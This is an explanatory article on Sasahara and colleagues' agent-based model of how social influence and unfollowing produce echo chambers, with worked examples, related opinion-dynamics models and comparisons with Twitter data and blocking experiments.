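# Sasahara and colleagues' model of how social influence and unfollowing create echo chambers

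## The question the paper asks and the rules of its model

Social media users choose whom to follow and unfollow, and many researchers suspect that this freedom helps sort them into echo chambers, groups that hear mostly their own opinions. Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Social influence and unfollowing accelerate the emergence of echo chambers*, asked how such groups could form on a platform where nobody starts out in one. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many users obey fixed rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern. The users begin with random opinions and follow each other at random. They then drift towards opinions near their own and unfollow accounts that show them distant ones. The researchers wanted to know when these two habits split the users into separate groups, and how fast.

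Kazutoshi Sasahara, Wen Chen, Hao Peng, Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia, Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer wrote the paper. All six listed an affiliation with Indiana University, though Sasahara's main post was at Nagoya University in Japan. The profile *Kazutoshi Sasahara* on researchmap, a directory of researchers, now lists a professorship at the Institute of Science Tokyo.

In the paper, an echo chamber is a group that meets two conditions, both network segregation and opinion polarization. Network segregation means that the follower network splits into groups with few or no links between them. Opinion polarization means that opinions divide into distinct groups, with similar opinions within each group. Either can occur alone, because people with opposed views can still follow each other, and a network can split into two groups that hold similar opinions.

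Polarization in this sense does not require extreme opinions. On the model's opinion scale, which runs from −1 to +1, a population with one camp at −0.3 and another at +0.4 is polarized even though everybody sits fairly near the middle. The standard for a homogeneous cluster is also loose, since any two members need only differ by less than the users' tolerance, which in most of the paper's runs is 0.4, a fifth of the whole scale.

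The echo chamber is related to the better-known filter bubble, a term that Eli Pariser coined in 2011. Sasahara and colleagues treat both as ways in which opinions fragment when algorithms filter and rank information, and they associate filter bubbles with search engines and echo chambers with social media feeds. Their model separates the two more sharply. A filter bubble can form around one person using a search engine, whereas an echo chamber requires other people and links among them. The model also has no ranking algorithm, and simulated users see the newest messages from the accounts they follow.

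### The models it builds on

The rule for opinion change is what modellers call bounded confidence, meaning that people listen only to opinions already close to theirs. In their 2000 paper *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, Deffuant, Neau and colleagues gave each agent an opinion between 0 and 1 and let random pairs meet. If the two opinions differed by less than a threshold, each agent moved towards the other by the same fraction of the gap. Otherwise, neither opinion changed. The reasoning was that people with distant views don't bother to discuss them, perhaps because they don't understand each other or their interests conflict.

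With a high threshold, all agents in that model converge on one average opinion. With a low threshold, they form several clusters whose members no longer adjust to anyone outside, and the maximum number of clusters is roughly one divided by twice the threshold. Deffuant and colleagues also ran the model on a square grid, where each agent could talk only to four neighbours. The grid never changed, so an agent could ignore a neighbour it disagreed with but could not replace that neighbour.

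In 2006 Holme and Newman, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, let the network and the opinions change together. Opinions in their model are labels, a bit like religions, and no two are closer than any others. At each step the simulation picks a person at random. With probability φ it takes a random one of that person's links and moves the far end to somebody who shares the person's opinion. Otherwise the person copies the opinion of a random neighbour. The process always ends with the network in separate pieces, within which everyone holds the same opinion, and φ determines how large the pieces are. With four links per person on average and ten people per opinion at the start, one giant community includes most of the population when φ is below about 0.46, and only small communities form when it is above that value.

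Neither model contains messages, so the agents respond directly to each other's opinions. Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012) modelled how messages are shared in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*. Their agents pass messages along a social network but can pay attention to only a portion of what reaches them. A few memes (pieces of content that people pass on) go viral and most do not, even though the model doesn't assume that some ideas have more intrinsic value than others. Flammini and Menczer worked on both this model and the echo chamber model.

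In Sasahara and colleagues' model, users break a link that has just brought them an opinion far from their own, and the replacement may be anybody. Holme and Newman's simulation instead breaks a link at random, possibly one to someone who agrees, and requires the replacement to agree. Sasahara and colleagues' rule is closer to what an annoyed user does on Twitter, and it separates unfollowing from the search for like-minded people.

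Sasahara and colleagues' claim that nobody had studied selective unfollowing before is too broad. In the 2017 conference version of their paper, they credit a similar result to a 2011 paper by Henry, Prałat and Zhang, who put Thomas Schelling's model of segregation on a network. Information does not spread in the 2011 model. The new part of Sasahara and colleagues' model is selective unfollowing by users who encounter opinions through shared messages.

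Message sharing also lets strangers influence a user's opinion. If A writes a post and B reposts it, B's follower C may move towards A's opinion without following A. A does not move in return. In Deffuant and colleagues' model, agents at 0.10 and 0.30 who each cross half the gap meet at 0.20, so their average stays the same. In the echo chamber model, a reader at 0.10 moves to 0.20 while the writer stays at 0.30, so the average rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The population's mean opinion can therefore change over time, and a user whose posts spread widely can influence many readers while keeping the same opinion.

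### The rules in order

The simulation begins with N users and E follow links placed at random between them. A user's friends, in the paper's vocabulary, are the accounts the user follows, and they need not follow back. Many of the runs have 100 users and 400 links, so each user has four friends on average. Every user starts with a random opinion o between −1 and +1.

Each user has a screen that shows the l most recent messages posted or reposted by friends (l is 10 in the paper's example run). Each message carries an opinion value m and the identities of its author and whoever reposted it. A message is concordant with the reader's opinion o if |o − m| < ε and discordant otherwise. The paper calls ε the confidence bound; a plainer word is "tolerance". The opinion scale is twice as wide as the one in Deffuant and colleagues' model, so a tolerance of 0.4 corresponds to a threshold of 0.2 in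 their model, for which their rule of thumb allows about two clusters.

At every time step the simulation activates one random user i, who reads the screen and changes opinion as follows:

$$o_i(t+1) = o_i(t) + \mu \, \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{l} I_\epsilon(o_i(t), m_j)\,(m_j - o_i(t))}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} I_\epsilon(o_i(t), m_j)}$$

The indicator $I_\epsilon$ equals 1 for a concordant message and 0 for a discordant one, so the fraction is the average gap between the user's opinion and the concordant messages on the screen. The influence strength μ is the share of that gap the user crosses in one step. If the screen holds no concordant message, the formula divides zero by zero, and the sensible reading is that the user's opinion doesn't change.

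Writing $\bar{m}$ for the average concordant message turns the formula into

$$o_i(t+1) = (1-\mu)\,o_i(t) + \mu\,\bar{m}$$

and this form makes a limit of the model easy to see. As long as μ is no greater than 1, the new opinion lies somewhere between the old one and the average of some nearby messages. No user can ever pass the most extreme opinion already in circulation. Discordant messages do not pull, and they do not push either, so the model has no backlash in which an opposing view hardens the reader. It can merge and sort the opinions it began with, but it cannot widen their range. Anyone who wants to explain radicalization needs another mechanism.

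The active user also sends a message. With probability p, the repost rate, the user reposts a concordant message from the screen, if there is one. Otherwise the user writes a new message that expresses their own opinion.

Next, if the screen shows any discordant messages, then with probability q the user picks one at random, unfollows the friend who posted or reposted it, and follows someone else instead. Sasahara and colleagues call this swap rewiring. Because the user replaces each lost friend with exactly one new one, the total number of links stays constant, and so does the number of accounts each user follows. Follower counts can change, so some accounts can become popular. Unlike real users, the simulated users can't respond to an unpleasant feed by following fewer people.

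Sasahara and colleagues try three ways of choosing the new friend:

- *Random*: any user in the network whom the active user does not already follow.
- *Repost*: one of the original authors of the reposts on the active user's screen. This imitates discovering an account because a friend shared something from it.
- *Recommendation*: a non-friend who recently posted a concordant message. This imitates a platform that suggests like-minded accounts.

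Only recommendation guarantees that the new friend has recently posted something the user finds concordant. A repost is weaker evidence of agreement, because the friend who reposted the message found it concordant but the user may not have. As stated, the repost rule even allows a user to unfollow the friend who reposted a discordant message and then follow the message's author.

### One step with numbers

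For example, suppose a user has an opinion of 0.10, a tolerance of 0.4 and an influence strength of 0.5, and sees five messages on the screen.

| Opinion in the message | Gap from the user's 0.10 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.20 | concordant |
| −0.20 | −0.30 | concordant |
| 0.45 | +0.35 | concordant |
| 0.70 | +0.60 | discordant |
| −0.60 | −0.70 | discordant |

The average difference between the concordant messages and the user's opinion is (0.20 − 0.30 + 0.35) / 3, or about 0.083. The user's opinion moves by half of that, to about 0.142. The shift is small because the message at −0.20 cancels most of the effect of the other two.

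The user may now unfollow one of the friends who shared the messages at 0.70 and −0.60. With q at 0.5, the value in the paper's example run, this happens half the time. If the two messages came from different friends, each has a one in four chance of being unfollowed.

The user may unfollow a friend whose opinion is well within tolerance, because the rule depends on the opinion in the message and ignores the opinion of the person who passed it on. Suppose the message at 0.70 was a repost by a friend whose own opinion is 0.35. The message was concordant for that friend, with a gap of 0.35. The friend and the user were only 0.25 apart when the step began, yet the user may cut the link. Similarly, if a friend at 0.75 reposted the message at 0.45 from a stranger, the user moves towards the stranger's opinion even though the friend's own opinion is far outside the tolerance.

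The rules do not specify whether the user sorts messages for reposting and unfollowing by the old opinion or the new one. This makes no difference in the example, but it would if the second message were at −0.28 instead of −0.20. That message is concordant at first, but once the user moves to about 0.128, it is 0.408 away, just outside the tolerance. If the new opinion counts, a user can move toward a message and then unfollow its sender in the same step. The ambiguity probably has little effect on the overall pattern, since it concerns only messages near the edge of the tolerance, but an exact replication would have to follow the authors' code on this point.

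### Versions, code and demo

*Emergent Dynamics of Echo Chambers*, a two-page paper in Japanese by Sasahara, Ciampaglia and colleagues, presented the model at the 2017 annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, several years before the journal article. The rules, which used α for the unfollowing rate, were already close to the final ones, and so was the main claim that unfollowing is "a major driving force" behind polarized opinions and segregated networks. That version had four authors and did not compare the model with real data. Chen and Peng joined later. Chen ran simulations with Sasahara and analyzed data with Menczer, and Peng built an online demo.

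The enlarged team posted a preprint titled *On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers* on 10 May 2019. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Computational Social Science* that December, and the journal accepted it on 20 August 2020. The preprint, last revised five days later, now has the same title as the journal article, *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (2019). The new title omits "inevitability", though the abstract still calls echo chambers "somewhat inevitable" given the way social media work. The article appeared online on 11 September 2020 and in a 2021 issue of the journal, so citations give either year.

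A correction by Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed only two time labels in a picture of the evolving network. The labels were printed backwards, as "0001 = t" and "0002 = t", and the journal replaced them with t = 1000 and t = 2000. Only one user acts per time step, so in a population of 100, each user has had about ten turns by t = 1000.

The simulation code is on GitHub, and there is a web demo for a wider audience. In *How echo chambers emerge from social media*, Peng offers the demo partly as a way to "warn the public about the danger of social media". Users can vary three parameters and watch the network rearrange itself. The demo is much simpler than the paper's model. Links run both ways. Everybody sees all their neighbours' messages, so the demo leaves out limited attention. A dropped friend is always replaced at random, so it cannot show the effect of recommendations. The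 demo conveys how influence and unfollowing work together, but it is not suitable for checking the paper's numbers.

A repository for the demo, haoopeng's *echo-demo*, was still public on GitHub in April 2026. Another web simulation, *How social networks influence our opinions*, appears to be a later adaptation. Its simulated users argue over whether dogs are the best pets. It has controls for unfriending, tolerance and "influenceability".

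## Running the simulations: what produces echo chambers and how fast

The standard run in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* has 100 users, 400 links and ten messages on each screen. The tolerance is 0.4, and the influence strength, repost rate and unfollowing rate are all 0.5. Users start with random friends, so a typical screen shows opinions from all over the scale. As users adjust their opinions and swap friends, the messages on their screens become less diverse, opinions gather into two groups, and the network splits between them. The split is then permanent, because no links remain to carry messages between the groups and nobody sees a discordant message that would lead them to unfollow anyone.

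Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026), in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, object that the plots of this process come from a single run. They ran an adapted version 200 times, from 20 random starting points at each of ten tolerance values, again with 100 users and 400 links. In their version, users read friends' current opinions directly instead of through posts and reposts. They also defined an echo chamber more strictly, as a group in which every member can reach every other through follow links, at least half of the members' links stay inside the group, and opinions are practically identical. Every run produced at least one such group.

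This is weaker support than it sounds, because a population in complete agreement also counts as an echo chamber by that standard. Sasahara and colleagues' definition excludes such a consensus because the population hasn't divided. The average was 1.71 echo chambers per run, so more than a quarter of the runs must have ended with exactly one, and about 97% of users belonged to an echo chamber. The rerun confirms that these rules reliably produce closed, uniform groups, but it doesn't show that the population always splits across the whole range of tolerances Kataoka and colleagues tried (0.1 to 1.0 on the original paper's scale).

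### Tolerance and the number of groups

Sasahara and colleagues averaged 20 runs at each tolerance level and found that less tolerant populations split into more groups. Kataoka and colleagues found the same with their stricter count.

The pattern agrees with Deffuant and colleagues' rule of thumb for the number of opinion groups. For opinions between −1 and +1, *From anti-conformism to extremism* (Weisbuch, 2015) restates the rule as 1/ε, rounded down, where ε is the tolerance. That gives two groups at a tolerance of 0.4, as in the standard run. A tolerance of 0.3 gives three groups, near −0.66, 0 and 0.66, and a tolerance of 0.6 gives one.

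The rule works because a group draws in opinions from up to one tolerance away on either side, clearing a stretch of the scale about 2ε wide. The whole scale is 2 wide, so it has room for about 1/ε such stretches. Grouping starts at the ends. A user at +1 can only hear concordant opinions from below and so moves inwards, and opinions pile up a little way in from the edge. According to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), this instability then spreads towards the middle, leaving the final groups behind.

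The rule counts only large groups. *Persuasion dynamics* states this explicitly because some researchers also count small leftover groups, even single agents, and get much higher numbers. The rule also comes from models in which agents cannot cut ties with each other, and unfollowing changes the number of groups.

In *Consensus formation on adaptive networks* (2007), Kozma and Barrat let agents in Deffuant and colleagues' model replace a neighbour whose opinion lay outside their tolerance with a random agent. This is a closer forerunner of Sasahara and colleagues' rule than Holme and Newman's simulation, though it has no messages. On a fixed network, agents split into two large groups instead of reaching consensus when the tolerance fell below about 0.256 (about 0.51 on the −1 to +1 scale). Rewiring raised the tolerance needed for consensus, and faster rewiring raised it further.

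In *Opinion diversity and community formation in adaptive networks*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2017) simulated opinions on a 0 to 1 scale with a tolerance of 0.1. Four groups formed without rewiring, and five formed when rewiring was frequent. The outermost groups normally drift inwards as they absorb their neighbours. Frequent rewiring cut them off earlier, so they stopped at about 0.11 and 0.89 instead of 0.13 and 0.87. The groups next to them also stopped sooner, which left enough room for a fifth group in the middle. Tolerance therefore sets the approximate number of groups, but when it is close to a value where that number changes, the unfollowing rate can determine how many form.

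### Influence and unfollowing, apart and together

To separate the two habits, Sasahara and colleagues switched off each in turn.

| Case | Influence strength μ | Unfollowing rate q | Opinions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.1 | 0 | form groups | keeps its original links |
| Unfollowing alone | 0 | 0.1 | never change | sorts slowly by opinion |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | form groups | splits, much faster |

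Social influence without unfollowing polarizes users' opinions but doesn't segregate the network. Users in one camp still follow users in the other and see their posts, but those posts don't change their opinions.

Unfollowing alone produces echo chambers slowly because users choose replacement friends at random. While opinions are spread evenly over the scale, a user at 0 has about 40% of the population within tolerance, and a user at either end has only about 20%. Most replacements therefore fall outside the user's tolerance, and the user eventually unfollows them too.

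Reposting makes the search harder still, because it can separate users who agree. Under the model's rules, a user at 0 with a tolerance of 0.4 may drop a friend at 0.35 who reposts a message at 0.70, though this is not a result from the paper. Without reposts, that link could last indefinitely. Influence can end the conflict by moving the two users closer together, but not when μ is 0. A homogeneous group can then cover less than 0.4 of a scale that is 2 wide, so an evenly spread population would have to split into about five groups to meet the paper's definition, compared with two in the standard run.

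Social influence and unfollowing make each other more effective. Once influence has drawn opinions into two camps of similar size, any given user is compatible with about half the population, and friends from the same camp rarely repost anything the user objects to. Unfollowing in these models cuts like-minded people off from everyone else, but it also connects those who would otherwise never have heard each other. Kozma and Barrat found that many small opinion groups remained on a fixed network, because agents with similar opinions could be too far apart in the network to influence one another. When agents could rewire their connections, these small groups merged into the large ones.

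### How fast the split comes

Sasahara and colleagues then measured how long an echo chamber took to form for many combinations of μ and q. They ran 200 simulations per combination, with a limit of 100,000 steps per run, or about 1,000 turns for each of the 100 users. The time drops sharply once μ and q are both above 0.1. If either is near zero, a high value of the other does not make up for it, which fits the three cases above.

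The averages exclude runs that did not end in separate, homogeneous groups, because those runs have no separation time. The median combination kept 197 of its 200 runs, so at least half of the combinations lost no more than three. The exclusions hardly affect a comparison of speeds. They matter more for the claim that echo chambers are inevitable, because the excluded runs are the ones that count against it, and the median does not show how many runs the worst combinations lost.

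The time also grows linearly with the size of the network. Only one user acts per step, so a network ten times as large needs ten times as many steps to give everyone the same number of turns. Each user therefore needs about the same number of turns in a large network as in a small one. People on a real platform act simultaneously, so this would give no reason to expect a larger network to split more slowly there.

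### How users choose new friends

All the runs end in similar states, whether users pick replacements at random, from accounts whose posts were reposted, or from recommendations. But the speed and the fine structure of the network differ.

Recommendation more than doubles the speed at which echo chambers form. Users avoid most failed replacements because a recommended account has just posted something they find concordant.

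Choosing new accounts to follow from reposts doubles the number of closed triads, sets of three accounts in which one account's message can reach another both directly and through the third. When a user follows the author of a message that a friend reposted, the triad closes if the friend also follows the author, unless the user has just unfollowed that friend. This rule also produces the most skewed follower counts. An author whose messages circulate gains followers, who may repost the next message and bring in more. Users who happen to be popular early can therefore end up with a large share of the audience, even though no user in the model has more talent or better information than any other.

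A later model gives some idea of how much reposting contributes. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) compared runs in which the network sorted by opinion before opinions diverged with runs in which opinions diverged first. The network-first runs ended with 32% more closed triads than the opinion-first runs when users couldn't repost, and 98% more when they could. Reposting also raised unfollowings in the network-first runs by 34%. Users kept seeing reposts they disagreed with late in the run, when they would otherwise have seen little to object to.

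The finding that the choice of new friends doesn't change the end state depends on the model's hard limit on tolerance. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026) describes a model without this limit, where users respond to the average opinion of all their neighbours. In that model, random rewiring leads to consensus under the chosen settings, and any lasting polarization comes from how the network changes, largely from the recommendation algorithm. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, the tolerance limit already keeps distant opinions apart, so recommendation can only speed up the process.

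### Whether echo chambers are inevitable

Sasahara and colleagues' claim that echo chambers are "somewhat inevitable" is reasonable within the model when the tolerance is low, because the population can enter the split state but cannot leave it. Applying the claim to social media also requires assuming that everybody has the same fixed tolerance, nobody joins or leaves the platform, no news arrives from outside, nobody changes their mind for private reasons, and users unfollow people only over disagreement.

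Even when most of these assumptions hold, limited tolerance and unfollowing do not guarantee a split. Zhao and colleagues fixed tolerance at 0.45, for which the rule of thumb gives two groups, and simulated 500 users who followed 15 accounts on average. They ran each of 1,024 settings 36 times, and some runs ended in polarization and others in consensus. Without reposting, nearly all the network-first runs reached consensus, while with reposting a substantial share ended in two or more camps. The network can segregate first and still reach consensus because their index measures how many links join users within tolerance of each other, and such links can form an unbroken chain across the opinion scale. These users followed more accounts than those in the standard run, and ten recommended posts on their timelines could also change their opinions. Both features probably help consensus, so the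 result doesn't contradict the earlier simulations.

Yu and colleagues let agents occasionally jump to a random new opinion, as people may after a crisis, a religious conversion or a move to another country. In simulations with 1,000 agents, communities still formed, but many links between them remained, because an agent who has just changed sides keeps its old friends for a while. Opinions within each community were spread around a central value. More frequent jumps produced more links between the communities and a wider spread of opinions.

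In *Emergence of echo chambers in a noisy adaptive voter model*, Timpanaro (2024) found a clearer dividing line between one community and several, using a model where opinions are labels, as in Holme and Newman's. With enough random opinion change, the network remained one community. More rewiring brought back separate communities, each with a clear majority opinion. The number of available opinions barely affected where this transition occurred. In both Timpanaro's model and Holme and Newman's, agents replace a dropped neighbour with a like-minded one, which should favour echo chambers more than Sasahara and colleagues' random replacement does. This evidence suggests that echo chambers depend on how often people change their minds compared with how often they drop one another.

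In *Opinion groups formation and dynamics*, Grauwin and Jensen (2012) replaced the sharp limit of bounded confidence models with a probability of influence that falls steadily as the gap between opinions grows but never reaches zero. The population always reaches consensus in the end. The most extreme opinion can only move inwards, because everybody who holds it will eventually be influenced by somebody less extreme, and this continues until no difference remains.

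The groups may take a very long time to merge, however. Suppose two groups' opinions differ by twice the tolerance, and two people at that distance influence each other once in about 22,000 meetings. By Grauwin and Jensen's formula, the groups need about 22,000 rounds to merge, where a round has as many steps as there are agents. If the chance is one in 485 million, they need about 485 million rounds. A platform in that condition would look permanently divided to anyone who studied it, so in practice this result weakens the claim that echo chambers are inevitable more than it weakens the prediction that they will form.

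In *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, Li, Luo and Porter (2023) made tolerance depend on experience. Two agents become more receptive to each other whenever they compromise and less receptive whenever they fail to. Across a variety of networks, this produced fewer large opinion groups than a fixed tolerance did, and opinions took longer to settle. But the connections between agents never changed, so the study doesn't show what would happen if agents could unfollow each other before their tolerance had time to grow.

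When Grauwin and Jensen steadily replaced agents with new ones who had random opinions, groups could survive far longer than any of their members, although their average opinions drifted. Turnover can therefore help divisions last, because it counteracts the slow merging that a flexible tolerance would otherwise cause, but too much turnover dissolved the groups.

Grauwin and Jensen also point out that Kozma and Barrat's groups were stable partly because agents could never drop somebody they agreed with. Sasahara and colleagues' users can't do so either. If users sometimes unfollowed a friend out of boredom and followed a random replacement, links between the camps would keep reappearing. With a sharp tolerance limit, readers would ignore or resent any message that crossed those links, so the camps would be less isolated but would not merge. If there were also a small chance of influence across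 the limit, the camps would eventually merge, by Grauwin and Jensen's argument.

A common source of news may not hold a population together. Li and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who used a bounded confidence model with "environmental noise", for example from the media. In that model, differences in tolerance between agents could make their opinions end up further apart.

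Some later models change more of the setting. Nagura and Akiyama (2025), in *Emergence of echo chambers in social media communication involving multiple topics*, found that echo chambers formed when users discussed few topics and became less likely as the number of topics grew, presumably because two people who disagree on one topic may agree on another. When users gave more weight to topics they saw more often, echo chambers returned on the topics that most users considered important. Chueca Del Cerro (2026), in *The echoes from social media*, combined online and offline ties and found that even echo chambers built into the starting network did not always last. Kataoka and colleagues gave users factual beliefs that had to stay coherent with their opinions, and the share of users in opinion echo chambers fell from 97% to 19%, though some of that drop comes from the requirement that opinions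 be practically identical.

Sasahara and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other forces, including radicalization and repulsion, in which an opposing view drives the reader further away. *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (2019) presents a model of radicalization in which interaction with like-minded people can make moderate opinions extreme. Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno include repulsion in *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (2024). In their model, each post a user receives moves that user's opinion by 0.1, either towards the post or away from it, and repulsion becomes more likely as the gap between the post and the user's opinion grows. A user repelled by a post may also unfollow the account that posted it. Depending on the settings, the population ends up anywhere from consensus to echo chambers, and a small minority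 of stubborn extremists whose posts the platform promotes can turn a consensus into polarization.

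## Checking the model against Twitter data and later evidence

Sasahara and colleagues compared their model with a network of political retweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. Conover and colleagues had collected the tweets from a 10% random sample of all public tweets. They started with a few political hashtags, such as #TCOT ("Top conservatives on Twitter") and #P2 ("Progressives 2.0"), and kept adding hashtags that appeared alongside them. After they removed hashtags that weren't about US politics, 6,372 hashtags remained.

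The comparison uses only the largest part of the retweet network in which every user can reach every other by following links. This part has 18,470 users and 48,365 links and divides into two groups that roughly match conservatives and progressives. Everyone in it retweeted someone and was retweeted at least once, so it leaves out people who only read tweets or only retweeted others.

Retweets also show more division than some other kinds of contact. When Conover and colleagues mapped which users mentioned each other in tweets, they found one large, politically mixed cluster. Sasahara and colleagues therefore tested their model on a more divided kind of contact by using retweets.

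### Fitting the model

The simulation has the same number of users as the retweet network. Sasahara and colleagues took the repost rate (p = 0.25) and the screen length (ten messages) from earlier work. They tried many combinations of the remaining parameters and settled on an influence strength μ of 0.015 and a tolerance ε of 0.65. For simplicity, users choose new friends at random. An earlier version of the preprint gives the fitted unfollowing rate q as 0.3, which anyone repeating the test would need, and also lists the screen length among the fitted values.

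The fitted influence is very weak. If the messages on the screen stayed the same, a user would need about 46 turns to move halfway to the messages' average opinion, compared with one turn in the standard run. The fitted value is also far below 0.1, the level that both influence and unfollowing had to exceed for echo chambers to form quickly in the smaller simulations. The fit therefore puts Twitter in the part of the parameter range where echo chambers form slowly.

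The tolerance is higher than the standard run's 0.4, and the 1/ε rule of thumb would predict one opinion group instead of two. The second group probably forms because these users drop friends much faster than they change their minds. Fast rewiring also made consensus harder to reach in Kozma and Barrat's model.

### From simulated reposts to a retweet network

The model produces a network of who follows whom, but the Twitter data show who retweeted whom. To make the two comparable, Sasahara and colleagues counted each simulated repost as a retweet linking two users. They took a snapshot of these links every ten epochs. An epoch has as many steps as there are users, so each user acts about once per epoch. Each snapshot contains the latest 48,365 distinct links, the same number as in the real network. As with the real data, they then kept only the largest part in which everybody can reach everybody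 else, so the simulated and real networks generally have different numbers of users.

They measured how far each network had split with a segregation index:

$$s = 1 - \frac{|E_b|}{2d\,|C_+|\,|C_-|}$$

Here $|E_b|$ is the number of links between the two groups, $|C_+|$ and $|C_-|$ are the sizes of the groups, and d is the network's density, the share of all possible links that exist. The factor of 2 accounts for links running in either direction. The denominator is the number of links expected between the groups in a random network of the same density. An index of 0 means that the groups are as connected as they would be by chance, and 1 means that no links join them.

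For example, a network of 100 users and 400 links, divided into two groups of 50, has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible links, so its density is about 0.0404. A random network with the same density would have 2 × 0.0404 × 50 × 50, or about 202, links between the groups. If the actual network has only 20, the index is 1 − 20/202, or about 0.90.

The index depends on how users are divided into groups, which differs between the two networks. Simulated users belong to one group if their opinion is below zero and to the other if it is zero or above. For the real users, the groups come from label propagation, a method in which each user repeatedly takes the label most common among their neighbours. This method favours groups with few links between them, so it will tend to raise the index for the real network but not for the simulated one.

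The Twitter data contain no opinion scores, so Sasahara and colleagues inferred opinions from hashtags. They recorded which hashtags each user had posted as a list of ones and zeros, then measured how far apart two users' lists were. In the simulation, the distance is the difference between two users' opinions. Hashtags are a rough substitute for opinions, since two people who agree may post about different subjects, and people sometimes use the other side's hashtag to reach its audience.

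### How much the match shows

Sasahara and colleagues stopped the simulation when its segregation index reached the value observed on Twitter. They had to stop it at some point because the model eventually removes every link between users who disagree, and the real network still had some. The match in segregation is therefore not evidence for the model, which has to be tested by checking whether other features of the network also match at that moment.

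Sasahara and colleagues compared the simulated retweet network with the real one from Twitter on two measures. The fraction of closed triads in the simulated network was consistent with that in the real one. In both networks, the distances between users' opinions had two peaks, one at a small distance for pairs in the same group and one at a large distance for pairs in different groups.

The triads are the better evidence, because the stopping rule doesn't guarantee them. The printed formula for the fraction of closed triads appears to have the wrong denominator. A replication could instead divide by N(N − 1)(N − 2), the number of closed triads possible in a directed network of N users, to get a true fraction.

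The two peaks in the distribution of distances between users are weaker evidence. The early preprint describes 0.65 as the tolerance needed to reproduce the two opinion clusters in the Twitter data, and almost any population with two clusters will have many small distances, many large ones and fewer in between. The shapes of the distributions also match only loosely, because the Twitter distances are between hashtag lists and the model's are between points on a line.

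Sasahara and colleagues' main hypothesis was that both influence and unfollowing are needed to produce patterns like those on Twitter. A single snapshot can't establish this, because Americans in 2010 already belonged to two political camps before they followed anybody on Twitter. In the 2011 model by Henry, Prałat and Zhang, unfollowing alone can segregate a network if opinions start out divided in this way. To test whether influence also played a part, researchers would need to track the same people over time and see whether their opinions moved closer to those of the accounts they followed.

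The simulated follower network is also unlike Twitter's. Its density of 0.00018 implies that each user follows about three accounts, so replacing one changes a third of what the user can see. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) studied politically active users. The median user followed 897 accounts in a 2020 sample and 432 in a 2022 sample.

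Choosing friends at random also can't reproduce one of Twitter's most obvious features, its uneven follower counts. In a random network with this density, only about one of the 18,470 users would have as many as 13 followers. The paper's simulations show that choosing friends from reposts produces accounts with far more followers, but the calibrated run, which matches Twitter's closed triads, doesn't use that rule.

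A second run addresses part of this problem by starting from a real follower network, which already includes popular accounts. The network has 14,818 users and 428,557 links, or about 29 friends per user. But these users had already chosen their friends, so some of the closed triads and like-minded links must have existed before the simulation began. The fair comparison is therefore with the starting network, because only changes from it can be due to the model's rules.

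### Evidence that people unfollow over disagreement

To look for unfollowing in real accounts, Sasahara and colleagues tracked 16,317 Twitter users in spring 2020. They report in an appendix that 18.5% of the users had fewer friends at the end than at the start.

This figure probably understates how many people unfollowed someone, since a user who dropped ten accounts and added ten would show no change. But a user's friend count also falls when a friend deletes their account or Twitter suspends it. The figure also doesn't measure opinions. People unfollow accounts that post too often or no longer interest them, so evidence for the model's rule would have to show that users drop accounts they disagree with more often than accounts they agree with.

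Martel and colleagues come closer to testing for disagreement. In December 2020, they used ten human-looking Twitter accounts they had created, five Democratic and five Republican, to follow 2,010 users who had posted or reposted campaign hashtags for Trump or Biden. They randomly assigned each user a follower from the user's own party or the other one. Users were about 12 times more likely to block an account from the other party than one from their own. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that roughly 6% of users blocked the account when it was from the other party and about 0.5% when it was from their own.

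A second experiment with 2,003 users, from March to May 2022, added politically neutral accounts. Users were about four times more likely to block an opposing account than a neutral one, and the researchers found no difference in blocking between neutral accounts and accounts from the user's own party. Users therefore blocked accounts for opposing their politics, not merely for failing to share them. This supports Sasahara and colleagues' decision to model unfollowing separately from the search for like-minded friends.

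Participants' reasons for blocking accounts in survey experiments also fit the model fairly well, since the model's users react to the content on their screens. Of 1,240 participants, 96 chose to block an account that had supposedly just followed them. The most common reason, given by 27% of the 96, was that they never wanted to see the account's posts. Only 5.2% mainly wanted to stop the account from seeing their own posts.

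But disagreement did not fully explain the blocking. In the first field experiment, Democrats were 26 times more likely to block Republican accounts than Democratic ones, while Republicans were only about three times more likely to block Democratic accounts than Republican ones. The experimental Republican accounts had reposted lower-quality and more toxic material, and in a separate survey of 3,057 people, Democrats were more likely to say they would block people for sharing falsehoods or hate speech. The gap between the parties was much smaller in the survey experiment, where the profiles had no posts. The model does not account for such differences in content, since it treats polite and abusive messages as equally offensive if they express the same opinion.

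Blocking a new follower also differs from unfollowing. Users in the model stop receiving another account's messages, whereas people in these experiments stopped a follower from receiving theirs. They had never chosen to follow that account, and people may be slower to drop one they did choose, especially if it belongs to a friend or colleague.

In *Partisan Blocking*, Kaiser, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022) studied existing ties and found that people's willingness to block or unfollow a friend who shares misinformation depends on the friend's politics. Vaccari told Nieman Lab (2022) that a drawback of relying on such tools to protect people from false information is that people use them "in a way that is partisan". Users tolerate a message from their own side that would lead them to unfollow someone on the other side. Sasahara and colleagues' unfollowing rule cannot represent this difference,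 because it depends only on the message.

### How often people unfollow

How often people unfollow matters as well as whom they unfollow, and the rates on Twitter are low. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 accounts that had spread health misinformation. Over six months in 2023, only 0.52% of these ties ended each month. At that rate, about 94% would last a year.

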